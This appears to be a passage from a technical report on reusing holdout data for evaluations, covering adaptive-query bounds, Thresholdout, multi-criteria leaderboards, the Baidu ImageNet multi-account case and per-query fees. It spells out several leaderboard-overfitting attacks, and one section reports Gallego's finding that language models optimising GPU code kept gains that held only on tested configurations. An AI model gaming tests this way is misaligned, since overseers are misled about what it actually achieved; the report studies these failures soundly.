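The analyst identifies the items with a technique for catching film pirates. A company can give each customer a copy with different watermarks, chosen so that if several customers mix their copies to make a pirated one, it still exposes at least one of those customers. In the proof, the organiser's items correspond to the colluding customers, and his answers correspond to the pirated copy. Hardt and Ullman's analyst needs about *n*² queries to expose one item, and repeats the procedure for almost every item in the pool. Steinke and Ullman used an interactive code, in which the company cuts off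 each pirate as soon as it finds him. This exposes the whole group with on the order of *n*² queries in total. In both proofs, encryption hides from the organiser the parts of each query that concern items he doesn't hold.

The results assume the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption. The results also require each item to have many attributes, because with few attributes a large sample covers the whole population and there is nothing to overfit. An organiser with unlimited computing time can answer exponentially many queries if the number of attributes is not too large. When that number is of order *n*² or more, Steinke and Ullman's limit applies even with unlimited computing time.

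Randomness is also essential. In *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) proved that an analyst with unlimited computing power can force any deterministic method into an error of more than 10 points within about *n* log *n* queries. The analyst lists every pool consistent with the answers so far, simulates the organiser's rule on each one, and picks a query for which any accurate answer will eliminate a constant fraction of the list. Pseudorandom numbers derived from the sample itself are enough against real developers, whose computing power is limited.

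This limit matters even for the 1,000 diagnoses, where *n*² is a million queries, because the classic sample-size formula, solved for *k*, gives only about *n*²α⁴ queries. That is 100 queries at an error α of 10 points and six at 5 points, even without the constants.

### What small pools can guarantee

*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2020) combines the sharpest available proof techniques into an explicit error margin for answers with Gaussian noise. It finds that adding noise often gives weaker guarantees than much simpler methods. With 1,000 checks, ten adaptive queries and 95% confidence, the formula guarantees noisy answers only to within about 34 percentage points. Splitting the pool into ten parts of 100, one for each query, guarantees answers to within 17 points.

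Rounding, which Rogers and colleagues used as a second baseline, does slightly better still. If the organiser reports scores to the nearest 3 or 4 points, the union bound over the smaller tree of possible systems guarantees about 15 points.

The next table extends the comparison to larger numbers of queries. It shows how many checks each method needs to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that all *k* answers are within 10 points of the truth.

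| Adaptive queries | Splitting the pool | Rounding | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 2,400 | 12,000 |
| 100 | 41,000 | 24,000 | 33,000 |
| 1,000 | 530,000 | 243,000 | 104,000 |

Adding noise requires fewer checks than splitting beyond about 70 queries, where both need about 28,000 checks. It requires fewer than rounding beyond about 190 queries, where both need about 46,000. Few organisers can afford that many expert judgments, so most pools of expert grades are too small to benefit from the √*k* advantage. Collections of votes or crowdworkers' labels can be large enough.

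Thresholdout's original proof is even less helpful at this scale. For 100 queries, a budget of 10 and the same 10-point error, it requires about 14 million holdout items. The proof sets the noise scale at 0.012 points to keep the answers accurate, and noise that small can mask a single item's effect on an answer only if the pool is enormous. The requirement hardly grows with the number of queries, but splitting would still need fewer items for any number of queries under about 30,000. Dwork and colleagues say that the proof's settings are not meant for direct use, and their own experiment used looser ones.

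These guarantees cover the worst possible analyst, and for Gaussian noise there is limited room to tighten them with better mathematics. Rogers and colleagues designed an attack on 5,000 items that produced errors within a factor of 2.5 of their upper bound, even with 50,000 queries. For Thresholdout, they found a large gap between the proven bound and the worst error they could produce, and the gap widened as the number of queries grew, so Thresholdout may be much safer in practice than anyone has proved. Most developers are also not trying to break the test, and *Generalization for Adaptively-chosen Estimators via Stable Median* (2017) notes that in many applications adaptivity does much less harm than in the adversarial setting behind the lower bounds.

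### Guess and Check, and the end of the budget

Rogers and colleagues' own method, Guess and Check, takes advantage of this difference between real developers and worst-case ones. The organiser splits the pool into a guess set and a holdout. The organiser can use any method to propose an answer from the guess set, with an error margin, say 61% ± 10 points, and then compares it with the holdout score. If the holdout score is reliable to within 6 points, the proposal passes when the two are no more than 4 points apart. The developer receives a passing proposal unchanged. If the proposal fails, the developer gets a rounded holdout score, and later answers need more evidence. As with the Ladder, the guarantee comes from counting possible histories, which are few as long as most guesses pass.

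In simulations, Guess and Check outperformed splitting and rounding once the dataset had about 2,000 items. It could answer roughly 100 times as many queries as the best worst-case bound for noise allowed. In one run with 30,000 items, only four of 40,000 proposals failed. But the simulated analyst was not very adaptive, since her hard adaptive queries came only at positions 4, 9, 16 and so on, or about 200 times in 40,000. A company that chooses every new version by looking at the last score would see more failures and wider margins.

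When the data have been used too heavily, Guess and Check can keep answering indefinitely, though its margins may become too wide to be useful, while Thresholdout stops answering. Scores that Thresholdout has already reported keep their guarantee, but no developer can get another score from it, including those whose systems never overfitted. If several companies share a pool, one company that submits badly overfitted systems can use up the budget for all of them. The organiser must then buy new checks or publish scores without a guarantee.

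### Answering only pass or fail

Much smaller pools are enough if developers don't need a numerical score. In *The Generic Holdout*, Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018) proposed that the organiser report only whether a claim passed a test on the holdout. They intended this as an alternative to preregistration, in which scientists commit to a hypothesis before seeing any data. Under their scheme, scientists can explore one part of the data freely and test as many ideas as they like on the holdout, provided they stop after a few successes.

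Suppose developers submit up to *k* claims and stop once *c* of them have passed. A history consists of a long run of failures with at most *c* passes, so there are at most about *k*^*c* different claims that could ever come up for testing. If each test wrongly passes a false claim with probability at most *p*, the chance of any false pass is therefore at most

$$k^{c}\,p$$

The size of the holdout needs to grow only like *c* log *k*.

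The hospital group might use its 1,000 cases to certify systems that agree with the specialists more than half the time. If it tests up to 100 systems and stops after three passes, a passing score of 59.2% keeps the risk of any false certificate below 5%. For 1,000 systems, the passing score rises only to 60.9%. If the group stops after one pass, 56.2% is enough for 100 systems, the same score it would need if the companies had fixed all 100 in advance.

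Overfitted submissions do little damage here because a rejection reveals little, whereas under Thresholdout each one would use up part of the budget. Nakkiran and Błasiok also describe the reverse arrangement, in which a scientific journal keeps a holdout set secret and uses it to test papers that have already passed peer review. The journal can confirm any number of true findings, and it retires the holdout after rejecting a few false ones.

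A high passing score also excludes useful systems. A system with a true accuracy of 55% would meet the 59.2% standard less than 1% of the time. Like the Ladder, the scheme doesn't show how close a failed system came to passing, so it is better suited to a buyer or medical regulator who needs a yes-or-no answer than to an engineer who wants to improve a product. The organiser needs a second holdout to publish scores for the systems that pass.

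## Leaderboards that report many criteria

The Ladder needs less data because it follows a single ranking, in which the top score can rise by a given margin only a limited number of times. But most organisers of human evaluations publish scores for several criteria or kinds of task, since a clinic and an advertising agency want different things from a language model. Allouah and Duchi's main result is that the shared pool may have to be much larger when developers can compete for first place in many rankings at once.

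### Several criteria, several winners

In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models from LMArena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena. They sorted the prompts by topic and ranked the models within each topic. The data processing ranking had a correlation of only 0.60 with the overall ranking. Three Claude models were in the top five for data processing, although none was in the overall top 20. Minimax-m1 came 19th overall and first in mathematics. Jung and colleagues also built a prototype in which users choose topics, set a weight for each and see the resulting ranking.

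Other organisers ask each voter several questions. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 participants compare pairs of models on reasoning, communication style, fluidity, trust and overall quality. Grok-3 came second on reasoning and eighth on communication style. But Gemini 2.5 Pro led on all five criteria, so it would also lead under any weighted average of them.

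Each extra score also tends to be based on less evidence. The mathematics result for minimax-m1 came from 138 wins and 30 losses, which gives its win rate a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Petrova and colleagues' participants declared a tie on trust 65% of the time, compared with 10% on overall quality.

Suppose the hospital group starts grading how clearly each system explains its diagnosis, as well as whether the diagnosis is right. Company A's system gets 80% for accuracy and 60% for clarity, Company B's gets 70% and 75%, and Company C's gets 76% and 70%. A hospital that puts more than about 71% of the weight on accuracy will rank A first, one that puts less than about 45% on accuracy will rank B first, and one in between will rank C first. Each system is best under some weighting, and each company can use the group's scores to learn how to stay ahead.

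Real evaluations may contain only a few such contenders. In *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, Shan, Ai and Ren (2026) counted the models that no rival beat on every criterion in three sets of Arena votes. They found 3 of 35 models with five criteria, 3 of 12 with eight criteria, and 5 of 8 with nine criteria. This count can include models that lead under no weighting of the criteria. If one model scores 100% and 0% on two criteria and another scores 0% and 100%, a third with 40% on both is counted because neither beats it on both, but at least one of them outscores it under any weighting.

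### Frontier capacity

Allouah and Duchi ask how often a new system can take the lead. Choose a margin γ and a set of weightings that users may request. Now arrange systems in order of submission so that each newcomer beats every earlier system by at least γ under some permitted weighting, which can be a different one each time. *Frontier capacity* is the length of the longest such sequence. In symbols, let *s*ₜ be the list of scores of system *t*, and *w*ₜ the weighting that favours it. The condition is

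$$w_t\cdot(s_t-s_i)\ge\gamma\quad\text{for every earlier system } i$$

In their two-criterion example, one system is perfect on the first criterion and useless on the second, and another has the opposite scores. Each leads by 100 points when all the weight is on the criterion where it is perfect. A system that is useless on both could have come before them, so the capacity at a margin of 100 points is three, compared with two if there were only one criterion.

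The capacity grows quickly with more criteria. With ten criteria, there are 252 ways for a system to score 100% on exactly five and 0% on the rest. Suppose there is one system for each. If a user weights one system's five strong criteria equally and ignores the others, that system gets 100%, and every other system gets at most 80% because it is strong on at most four of them. So at a margin of 20 points, at least 252 systems can take the lead one after another, while a single ranking allows only six, at 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. This also works with less extreme scores. If the same systems score 70% on their strong criteria and 60% on their weak ones, each can lead by 2 points.

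Most of this capacity comes from letting users mix criteria. If users can rank systems on only one criterion at a time, each of the ten criteria can produce at most five improvements of 20 points, so the leader can change at most 51 times, counting the first system. If users can choose any weighting, the capacity at a fixed small margin grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

### From log *k* to √*k*

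The theorem concerns a leaderboard that must show, for any weighting requested, the score of the best system submitted so far. Write *M* for the frontier capacity at a margin proportional to the permitted error. For a fixed error and confidence level, the pool must contain roughly

$$n\approx\log k+\sqrt{\min(k,M)}$$

checks. This leaves out constants and some smaller factors, and the upper and lower bounds use somewhat different margins.

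When the number of criteria is fixed, *M* is constant and the required pool grows only like log *k* as submissions accumulate. Adding criteria raises *M* exponentially until it reaches *k*, at about log *k* criteria, up to a constant factor. From then on, the leaderboard needs on the order of √*k* checks, as many as for *k* arbitrary adaptive queries. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million doubles log *k* but multiplies √*k* by about 32.

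The natural logarithm of a million is only about 14, which is not far above the number of criteria many evaluations already report. But the theorem doesn't determine the constant, so an organiser cannot use it to decide whether five criteria are safe and ten are not. If users may look at only one criterion at a time, the √*k* penalty applies only when the number of criteria is of order *k* itself.

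### How a new leader gives away an answer

The lower bound comes from using the leaderboard to answer adaptive queries. Suppose an analyst wants to know the rate *r* at which some list of guessed labels is right. She takes the next system in the sequence of 252 and builds a modified version whose score on each criterion is nine-tenths of the original score plus one-tenth of *r*. Allouah and Duchi show that ordinary yes/no classifiers can have such scores.

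She submits it and requests the weighting that favours it. It scores between 90% and 100%, while earlier systems reach at most 82%, so it always takes the lead and the leaderboard has to show its score. If the leaderboard shows 94.7%, then *r* is 47%. An error of 1 point in the displayed score becomes an error of 10 points in *r*.

The analyst can repeat this for all 252 systems, choosing each new list of guesses after seeing the previous answers. A leaderboard that stays accurate throughout has answered 252 adaptive queries, so it needs a pool large enough to support that many. Hardt's attack on the Ladder also forced new records, but it ran out of known labels after a few rounds, whereas here the criteria supply the new records. Making users register their weightings in advance doesn't help, because the analyst in the proof fixes all of hers before she starts.

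In a simulation with 2,000 items, Allouah and Duchi used this method to collect the scores of coin-flip predictors, then took a majority vote of those that had beaten chance. With 4,096 submissions, the largest errors on the leaderboard were more than four times as large as those under a single ranking. Of the numbers of criteria they tried, 36 was the smallest that revealed the scores of all 4,095 coin-flip predictors.

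The pool must still grow if the leaderboard hides the scores and names only the winner. The analyst can submit two systems built on the same member of the sequence, one with the unknown rate *r* and the other with a known rate such as 50%. Both beat everything submitted earlier, so she learns from the winner whether *r* is above or below 50%. If it is below, she moves to the next member and compares *r* with 25%, then, if it is above 25%, with 37.5%, and so on. Four comparisons narrow a rate of 47% down to between 43.75% and 50%. This takes eight submissions instead of one, but the number per answer stays constant for a given accuracy, so the pool must still grow like √*k* when there are enough criteria.

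### The Frontier Ladder

Allouah and Duchi also designed a publishing rule for many criteria, the Frontier Ladder. The organiser keeps a list of published profiles, each with one score per criterion, and treats every submission as follows:

1. Compute its score on each criterion from the pool.
2. Find the weighting under which it gains most over the best profile on the list.
3. Add noise to that gain. If the result exceeds a margin, add noise to the submission's scores and put them on the list.
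4. Answer requests for any weighting from the list alone.

Step 2 has to search all permitted weightings. In the two-criterion example, suppose the system that is perfect on the first criterion is already on the list when the system that is perfect on the second is submitted, and the current user cares only about the first criterion. A rule that checked only that user's weighting would discard the second system. The next user, who cares only about the second criterion, would then see a best score of 0%, even though a system that is perfect on that criterion had been submitted.

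Each addition must beat the list by a margin under some weighting, so frontier capacity limits the number of additions. The organiser can therefore set the noise according to this capacity rather than the number of submissions. The organiser can also publish the whole list, which lets readers work out the best score for any weighting, and doing so does not require a pool of a larger order of size.

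A small margin lets more profiles onto the list. Each one reveals something about the pool, so the organiser needs more noise or more checks. A large margin keeps the list short but leaves out real improvements, so the best score shown can fall behind the true best.

The proof is of little practical use at ordinary scales. To keep errors within 5 points, it sets the margin at a quarter of a point. Its general formula then allows for about 640,000 additions, even with two criteria. Few evaluations receive that many submissions. With fewer, the formula shows no saving over adding noise to the best score, which already works with about √*k* checks. The true capacity may be far lower than the formula's figure. Allouah and Duchi list finding simpler rules that work at realistic sample sizes as an open problem.

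### Routers with detailed feedback

The router attack from the section on the Ladder, which randomly mixes the answers of two existing models, also had a version in which the leaderboard revealed more than new overall records. It published a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all tasks and better on at least one. For the final majority vote, the attacker kept the published routers whose overall score was above the average of the two models' scores.

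Both versions used the same four benchmarks, with a new random split between reused and held-out questions in each of the 250 trials. The next table shows how many random routers had their results published in an average trial.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused questions | Submissions | Published with task scores | Published with single scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 32,768 | 1,018 | 2.2 |
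| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 2,048 | 529 | 2.3 |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 32,768 | 12,964 | 0.008 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 32,768 | 1,787 | 1.8 |

On HELM Lite, about 40% of random routers passed the test for detailed feedback, because a router is likely to do unusually well on some combination of the ten tasks. Under the single-score rule, only two routers in all 250 trials set a record.

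Allouah and Duchi call the final router a false winner if it ranks first among the real models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones. With task scores, this happened in 95.2% of trials on average, ranging from 88.4% to 100% across benchmarks, compared with an average of 48.5% for single scores. The final router did not come first on the held-out questions in any trial. On HELM Lite, with detailed feedback, its average rank was 1.02 on the reused questions and 4.06 on the held-out ones, close to the ranks of the two models it was built from.

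The few failures with detailed feedback probably occurred because the leaderboard had not published the scores of both underlying models, which the attacker needed to judge routers. Both scores were available in 95.2% of trials on average, exactly the rate at which the attack succeeded, and the lowest figures for the two rates also match.

The attacker used the task scores to win the overall ranking, in which every category counted equally. Publishing the breakdown can therefore make the overall score less valid, even if the organiser cares only about that score. Many leaderboards publish a score in every category for every system, which reveals more than the detailed rule in this experiment did.

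A margin helps less when a leaderboard reports many criteria. Allouah and Duchi published a router's task scores only if it led by more than half a point under some weighting. The false-winner rate on HELM Capabilities was still 66.8%, compared with 8.4% for single scores with the same margin. Larger margins lowered the rate further, but on three of the four benchmarks, very large margins made the published best scores less accurate because real improvements went unpublished.

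### Ordinary developers and human votes

An honest developer has no reason to submit 32,768 random routers, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how much of this damage occurs in normal model development. To find out, researchers would have to trace which comparisons guided the development of later models and then test the resulting gains on fresh data.

Their results weaken one common reason for trusting reused test sets. Hardt and Recht attribute the reliability of these test sets partly to the similarity of successive models and partly to the Ladder-like habit of publishing only clear improvements, though they don't think these explain everything. The habit gives less protection when there are many best results to improve on. Most relative gains on ImageNet carried over to new images, but this doesn't show whether gains would carry over on a leaderboard with many criteria, because ImageNet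 developers mainly competed on one score. Similarity between models may still protect such a leaderboard, since a model's real successors differ from it much less haphazardly than random routers do.

Some evidence from automated development is less comforting. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three language models improve programs for graphics chips. After each attempt, the model received the program's speed and correctness in every test configuration, and the search kept the new version if its combined score had risen. Nobody told the models to game the test, but 16 of 53 successful programs (30%) failed to show their gains in a configuration the models had been unable to test. The search kept one winning program for a physics simulation because of its gain on the smallest test grid, even though it had become slower on both larger grids.

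Gallego judged two of the 16 failures harmless, because the hardware left no room for improvement in the new configuration. Many of the others came from code written specially for the tested configurations. Since the held-out configurations differed from the tested ones by design, these failures are closer to narrow tuning than to adaptive overfitting. The study also had no comparison group that saw only the combined score, so it cannot show that detailed feedback made the problem worse.

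None of the four benchmarks in the router attack consists of human votes. *LiveBench* (2024) automatically scores answers against objectively correct ones, and Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite* (2023) consists of tasks such as answering exam questions, solving mathematics problems and answering questions about stories. Every model has a fixed score on every question, so Allouah and Duchi could score thousands of routers without running any model again.

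Stored expert grades have the same weakness. Once specialists have graded two systems' answers to the same 1,000 cases, an organiser can score any router that chooses between those systems without collecting new grades. A system that writes new answers needs new grades. On a voting site, each new model collects its own votes, mostly on new prompts, so a router's luck is not tied to particular questions. A majority vote of lucky routers would therefore not benefit from that luck. A developer could still inflate a score there by submitting many routers and reporting the one that scored highest.

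## Extra accounts, submission limits and paid queries

A cap on submissions is the simplest way to protect a shared pool. It adds no noise and hides no scores, but it works only if the organiser can tell which submissions come from the same team.

### Baidu and the ImageNet test server

In 2015, entrants to the ImageNet challenge, an annual image-recognition contest, could upload predictions for 100,000 test images to the organisers' server and receive a score. The upload page carried the rule "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week". On 19 May, ImageNet (2015) announced that one group had evaded this limit by creating several accounts. Two weeks later, it identified the group as a team from the Chinese search company Baidu. Between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions, more than 40 of them within five days in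 March. One account could have made about 48 submissions in that time without breaking the rule.

The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with those of other teams. They were also concerned about any new Baidu system built on the team's results. They asked the team not to use the server or enter the challenge for 12 months. The request covered all the challenge's tasks because the tasks shared some data.

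Ren Wu replied for the team, apologised for "this mistake" and put the total at about 200 submissions. He later denied cheating, according to AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015). He said he had read "you" in the rules as each individual, so the five people who wrote the team's paper could together have made about 260 submissions. He admitted that the team had twice made more than ten submissions in a week. His reading does not explain why five people needed 30 accounts. Baidu's own inquiry found that a team leader had directed junior engineers to exceed two submissions a week, and the company dismissed the leader.

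Nobody has published an estimate of how much the extra submissions improved the score. Baidu's reported error rate, the share of images whose correct label was not among the system's five guesses, started at 5.98%. It fell to 5.33% in a version of the team's paper, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2015), *Deep Image*, and to 4.58% on 11 May. Google had reported 4.8% in February. In a note added to the paper, quoted in VentureBeat's *Baidu apologizes for exceeding submission limit for ImageNet challenge*, Baidu promised to review the results with the organisers, but the organisers said they could not help any team do that. The team eventually withdrew *Deep Image*, citing a mistake in their submissions to the server.

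A rough calculation shows that picking the luckiest of many variants cannot explain a 1.4-point fall in the error rate. On 100,000 images, an error rate of 4.58% has a standard error of about 0.07 points. The luckiest of 200 equally good, independent variants would gain about 0.18 points, and the luckiest of the 48 that the rule allowed would gain 0.15. Breaking the cap therefore added about 0.03 points through this kind of selection, and less if the variants were similar.

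The organisers said the team had a second advantage because it could use test scores to choose what to work on next. The published error rates don't show how much this helped. In *AI 'cheating' scandal makes computer science sound like a sport* (The Conversation, 2015), Neil Lawrence pointed out that the organisers had a full record of the team's submissions and suggested analysing it. He saw a large difference between looking too often for extra information and setting out to game the contest.

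### Why a cap on each account is not enough

Organisers often cannot prove that several accounts belong to one team. *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (2025) describes a series of contests that limited evaluations. The organisers saw some evidence that competitors were registering more than once, but couldn't prove it and took no action.

Extra accounts make the majority-vote attack on a leaderboard much stronger. Suppose a test has 4,000 yes/no labels and each account can submit 48 lists of answers. An attacker with one account can submit random guesses, reverse the lists that score below 50%, and take the majority vote to reach a public score of about 53.5%. Thirty accounts allow 1,440 lists and a score of about 68%, although true accuracy is 50% in both cases.

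Teams can still learn from one another when submissions are strictly capped and every team registers honestly. The organisers of MS MARCO, a test of search systems, limit repeated submissions and record every submission. *MS MARCO* (2021) reports that the three busiest institutions on one leaderboard had made only 12, 11 and 7 submissions. But it warns that when groups learn what works from each other's results, part of what they learn may apply only to this sample of test queries. Groups that share code can also combine several promising methods that were all selected using the same test set.

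Suppose five companies may each submit four systems to be scored on the hospital group's 1,000 cases. If each company reacts only to its own scores, the union bound over the tree of possible systems guarantees that all 20 scores are accurate to within about 13 points. If every company also reacts to the others' published scores, the 20 submissions form a single adaptive series, and the guarantee weakens to about 27 points even though every company has kept to its limit of four.

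There is also no single safe number of submissions. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) says the key practical question for organisers who use the Ladder is how many submissions they can safely allow. It considers a competition with a cap of 120 submissions and shuffled answers, so that there is nothing real to learn. Contestants are more likely to overfit if they use a few features that happen to predict the shuffled answers.

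### The Ladder with several accounts

The Ladder, which publishes a score only when it beats the previous best by a margin, tolerates a huge number of submissions. If each account has its own Ladder, however, a contestant with several accounts can compare what they show. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, extended the proof to a contestant with *M* accounts. To keep the error below ε over *k* submissions, it is enough to have on the order of

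$$n\approx\frac{M\log k}{\varepsilon^{3}}$$

labels. One account's displayed score can rise only about 1/ε times, so *M* accounts can produce about *M*/ε rises in total. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with that total, and the required number of labels therefore grows in proportion to *M*. Ten accounts need ten times as many labels as one, and half the error still needs eight times as many.

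Zheng's full formula gives slightly smaller ratios. For 100 submissions, an error of 10 points and a 5% risk, it requires about 17,600 labels with one account and about 155,000 with ten. Reducing the error to 5 points with one account raises the requirement to about 132,000 labels.

In the extreme case, the contestant opens a new account for every submission. Each account has no earlier score to beat, so the Ladder shows every score and gives no more protection than an ordinary leaderboard. Zheng simulated the majority-vote attack in this setting on 1,000 labels, and the score climbed from 50% to about 80% within 1,000 submissions.

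A contestant with only two accounts can reach a perfect score if the leaderboard shows exact ranks, even if it hides all scores. She submits random guesses from account A, changes one label, and submits the result from account B. Whichever account ranks higher has that label right. She then changes another label in the better list and submits it from the lower-ranked account. If that account moves into the lead, the change was correct, and if not, she undoes it. She repeats this for every remaining label. An organiser can prevent this by giving accounts with nearly equal scores the same rank.

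Zheng's formula is only an upper bound. He knew of no attack that does as much damage as it allows, so extra accounts may harm the Ladder less than the formula suggests. He also doubted that the remedy was worthwhile, because limiting the error to 1 point takes about a million labels, which might be more useful as training data.

An organiser can make extra accounts useless by running a single Ladder for everyone, so that the displayed score changes only when someone sets a new overall record. Blum and Hardt's original bound then applies to all submissions together, even if teams learn from one another. The drawback is that most teams never see their own score.

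### A database that charges for each query

Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues (2018), in *The Everlasting Database*, proposed a system that needs no accounts at all. Developers pay for each query, and the organiser spends the money on new data. The organiser sets a permitted error τ, buys two samples of equal size, *S* and *T*, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Score the submitted system on both samples.
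2. If the two averages differ by no more than τ/2, return the average on *S* with a little noise, never more than τ/4, and charge a low price.
3. If they differ by more, retire both samples and buy two new ones, each three times as large. Charge the developer whatever part of the cost earlier income doesn't cover, and answer the query from the new samples.
4. Release the retired samples as free training data.

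Suppose τ is 5 points. Company A's system gets 61% on *S* and 59.5% on *T*. The gap is below 2.5 points, so the company pays the low price and receives a score within 1.25 points of 61%. Company B's system gets 66% on *S* and 60% on *T*. The system has overfitted *S*, so the company has to pay for the new samples.

The answers stay accurate because developers never see a score from *T*, which is used only to decide whether to release an answer. With high probability, the average on *T* is within τ/4 of the truth for every query answered. The average on *S* is within τ/2 of the average on *T*, and the noise adds at most τ/4, so the total error is at most τ. Each pair of samples has a maximum number of answers. By the time a pair reaches it, the low prices have brought in enough to pay for the next pair without anyone getting a high bill.

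Measured in the cost of one check, the low price for the *i*-th query is

$$\frac{96}{\tau^{2}\,i}$$

Because this price keeps falling, a developer who fixes *M* queries in advance pays at most (96/τ²)(1 + ln *M*) in total, with high probability. A developer whose *M* queries depend on one another may sometimes pay the high price, and the total is of order √*M*, ignoring logarithms. Going from 100 queries to 10,000 less than doubles the first bound but multiplies √*M* by ten. Neither cost could be much lower, because the number of checks needed grows at the same rates.

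Splitting queries among 30 accounts doesn't save money, since each price depends on the query and not on who sends it. A rich company can't buy an inflated score either, because if its system has overfitted, the fees it pays fund new samples that expose the overfitting.

Learning from rivals still causes a problem, but it now affects what companies pay rather than their scores. If Company B builds on A's published results, Woodworth and colleagues' cost guarantee covers only the two companies together. Whichever company submits the query that exposes the overfitting pays for the new data, and that charge can grow like √*M*. Woodworth and colleagues also offer a version, based on Thresholdout, that limits the price of each query but raises total costs. With one setting, *M* fixed queries cost on the order of (ln *M*)⁴ instead of ln *M*, and *B* adaptive ones cost *B*^0.8 instead of √*B*.

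### What these prices mean for human checks

The organiser must pay for the first two samples before any developer has paid a fee. For a risk parameter β, the stated starting budget is

$$\frac{36\ln(8/\beta)}{\tau^{2}}$$

checks. For 5-point accuracy and β = 0.05, that is about 73,000. The price guarantees then hold with 95% probability and the accuracy guarantee with 97.5%. Short texts labelled by crowdworkers at £0.41 each would cost about £30,000. At 500 dollars per case, the oncologists' rate from earlier in the report, the bill would be over 36 million dollars. The hospital group has 1,000 diagnoses, and with that budget the same formula would promise accuracy only to within 43 points.

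Early users also pay a lot. At 5-point accuracy, the first query costs as much as 38,400 checks, the hundredth as much as 384, and the ten-thousandth as much as about four. The first pair of samples is enough for at most 569 queries. If all 569 systems were fixed in advance, only about 2,000 checks would be needed for the same accuracy, by Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. Protection against adaptive developers therefore makes the initial pool about 36 times as large.

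Even that doesn't protect an adaptive developer from an unexpected charge. With these settings, each sample must reach about 27 million checks before the proof rules out the high price for even two mutually dependent queries. Woodworth and colleagues call their constants pessimistic and expect a tighter analysis to reduce them. They also note that there is no agreed description of "slightly adaptive" use, which makes it hard to simulate what ordinary developers would pay.

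The scheme also assumes that the organiser can always buy more checks from the same population at a fixed price. This may be nearly true for crowdworkers' labels, but a few dozen specialists cannot supply many more checks whenever someone overfits.

### When a worthless product is worth submitting

Fees also influence which systems developers submit in the first place. In *principal-agent hypothesis testing*, a regulator or other gatekeeper sets a statistical test, and a company that knows more about its product decides whether to pay to take it. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, showed that the same test can work well or badly depending on what a pass is worth. A company with a worthless product gains on average by submitting it if

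$$\text{prize}\times\text{chance of a false pass}>\text{fee}$$

In their example, a drug trial costs 10 million dollars. An ineffective drug passes 5% of the time and an effective one 80% of the time. If approval brings in 100 million dollars, a company that knows its drug is ineffective expects to lose 5 million and doesn't run the trial. If approval brings in a billion, it expects to gain 40 million. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be ineffective. If the test passed only 0.5% of ineffective drugs, companies would again expect to lose money by testing them.

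Bates and colleagues applied this to simplified versions of the US drug regulator's procedures, assuming total trial costs of 50 million dollars. If approval takes two successful trials, testing a placebo is profitable on average only if approval would be worth more than 80 billion dollars. If one success in two trials is enough, the threshold is about 1 billion dollars.

A fee can also reduce the amount of evidence needed. If the fee is a fifth of the prize, a test with up to a 20% chance of a false pass deters companies that know their product is worthless. For the same 80% chance of passing a good product, a test with a 20% false-pass rate needs less than half as many checks as one with a 5% rate. The looser test is riskier when companies believe in a worthless product, because a fifth of those products will pass.

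Reusing the pool for several submissions gives a system more chances to pass by luck. Suppose the hospital group's diagnoses are all yes or no, a certificate is worth 2 million dollars, and the pass mark on the 1,000 cases is 52.7%. A system that flips coins passes just under 5% of the time, so one attempt is worth about 94,000 dollars on average, less than a fee of 100,000. If the fee bought an account with 20 submissions, the chance of at least one pass would be about 62%, worth over 1.2 million dollars. The group must therefore charge for every submission.

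Even then, the fee is too low if the group reports scores. A company whose coin-flip system scores 47.3% or less can reverse every answer, resubmit, and be certain to pass. This almost doubles its chance of a certificate, to about 9.4%. That chance has an expected value of 187,000 dollars, while the company's average spending rises only to about 105,000 dollars. Reporting only pass or fail prevents this, because a company that fails can't tell whether its score was low enough for reversing the answers to guarantee a pass.

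Companies may also keep testing and stop when the results look good. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, designed payments that deter companies from submitting worthless products even then. The organiser keeps a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and, for a worthless product, has at most a 1-in-*a* chance of ever reaching the level *a*. With a fee of 100,000 dollars, the organiser can pay 1 million when the evidence reaches 20 and a further 5 million when it reaches 100. A company with a worthless product then earns at most 50,000 dollars on average from each payment, so on average it can't earn more than its fee. But the guarantee relies on new data at each step, and would fail if the company kept returning to the same 1,000 cases.

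### Whom fees exclude

One fee cannot suit all developers when a certificate is worth much more to some than to others. If it is worth 10 million dollars to one company, the hospital group's fee of 100,000 dollars is too low to deter that company from submitting a worthless system. A university laboratory with an excellent system but nothing to sell would pay the same fee and recover none of it.

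Developers who are unsure of their product also stay away. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) calculates a developer's expected profit using the chance of approval, averaged over the developer's own beliefs about the product. In the 10-million-dollar drug trial, a company certain that its drug works will take part if approval is worth more than 12.5 million dollars. A company that thinks its drug has a one-in-ten chance of working has only a 12.5% chance of approval, so it will take part only if approval is worth more than 80 million. Bates and colleagues add that a contract that keeps out worthless products may also keep out some good ones if their developers dislike risk.

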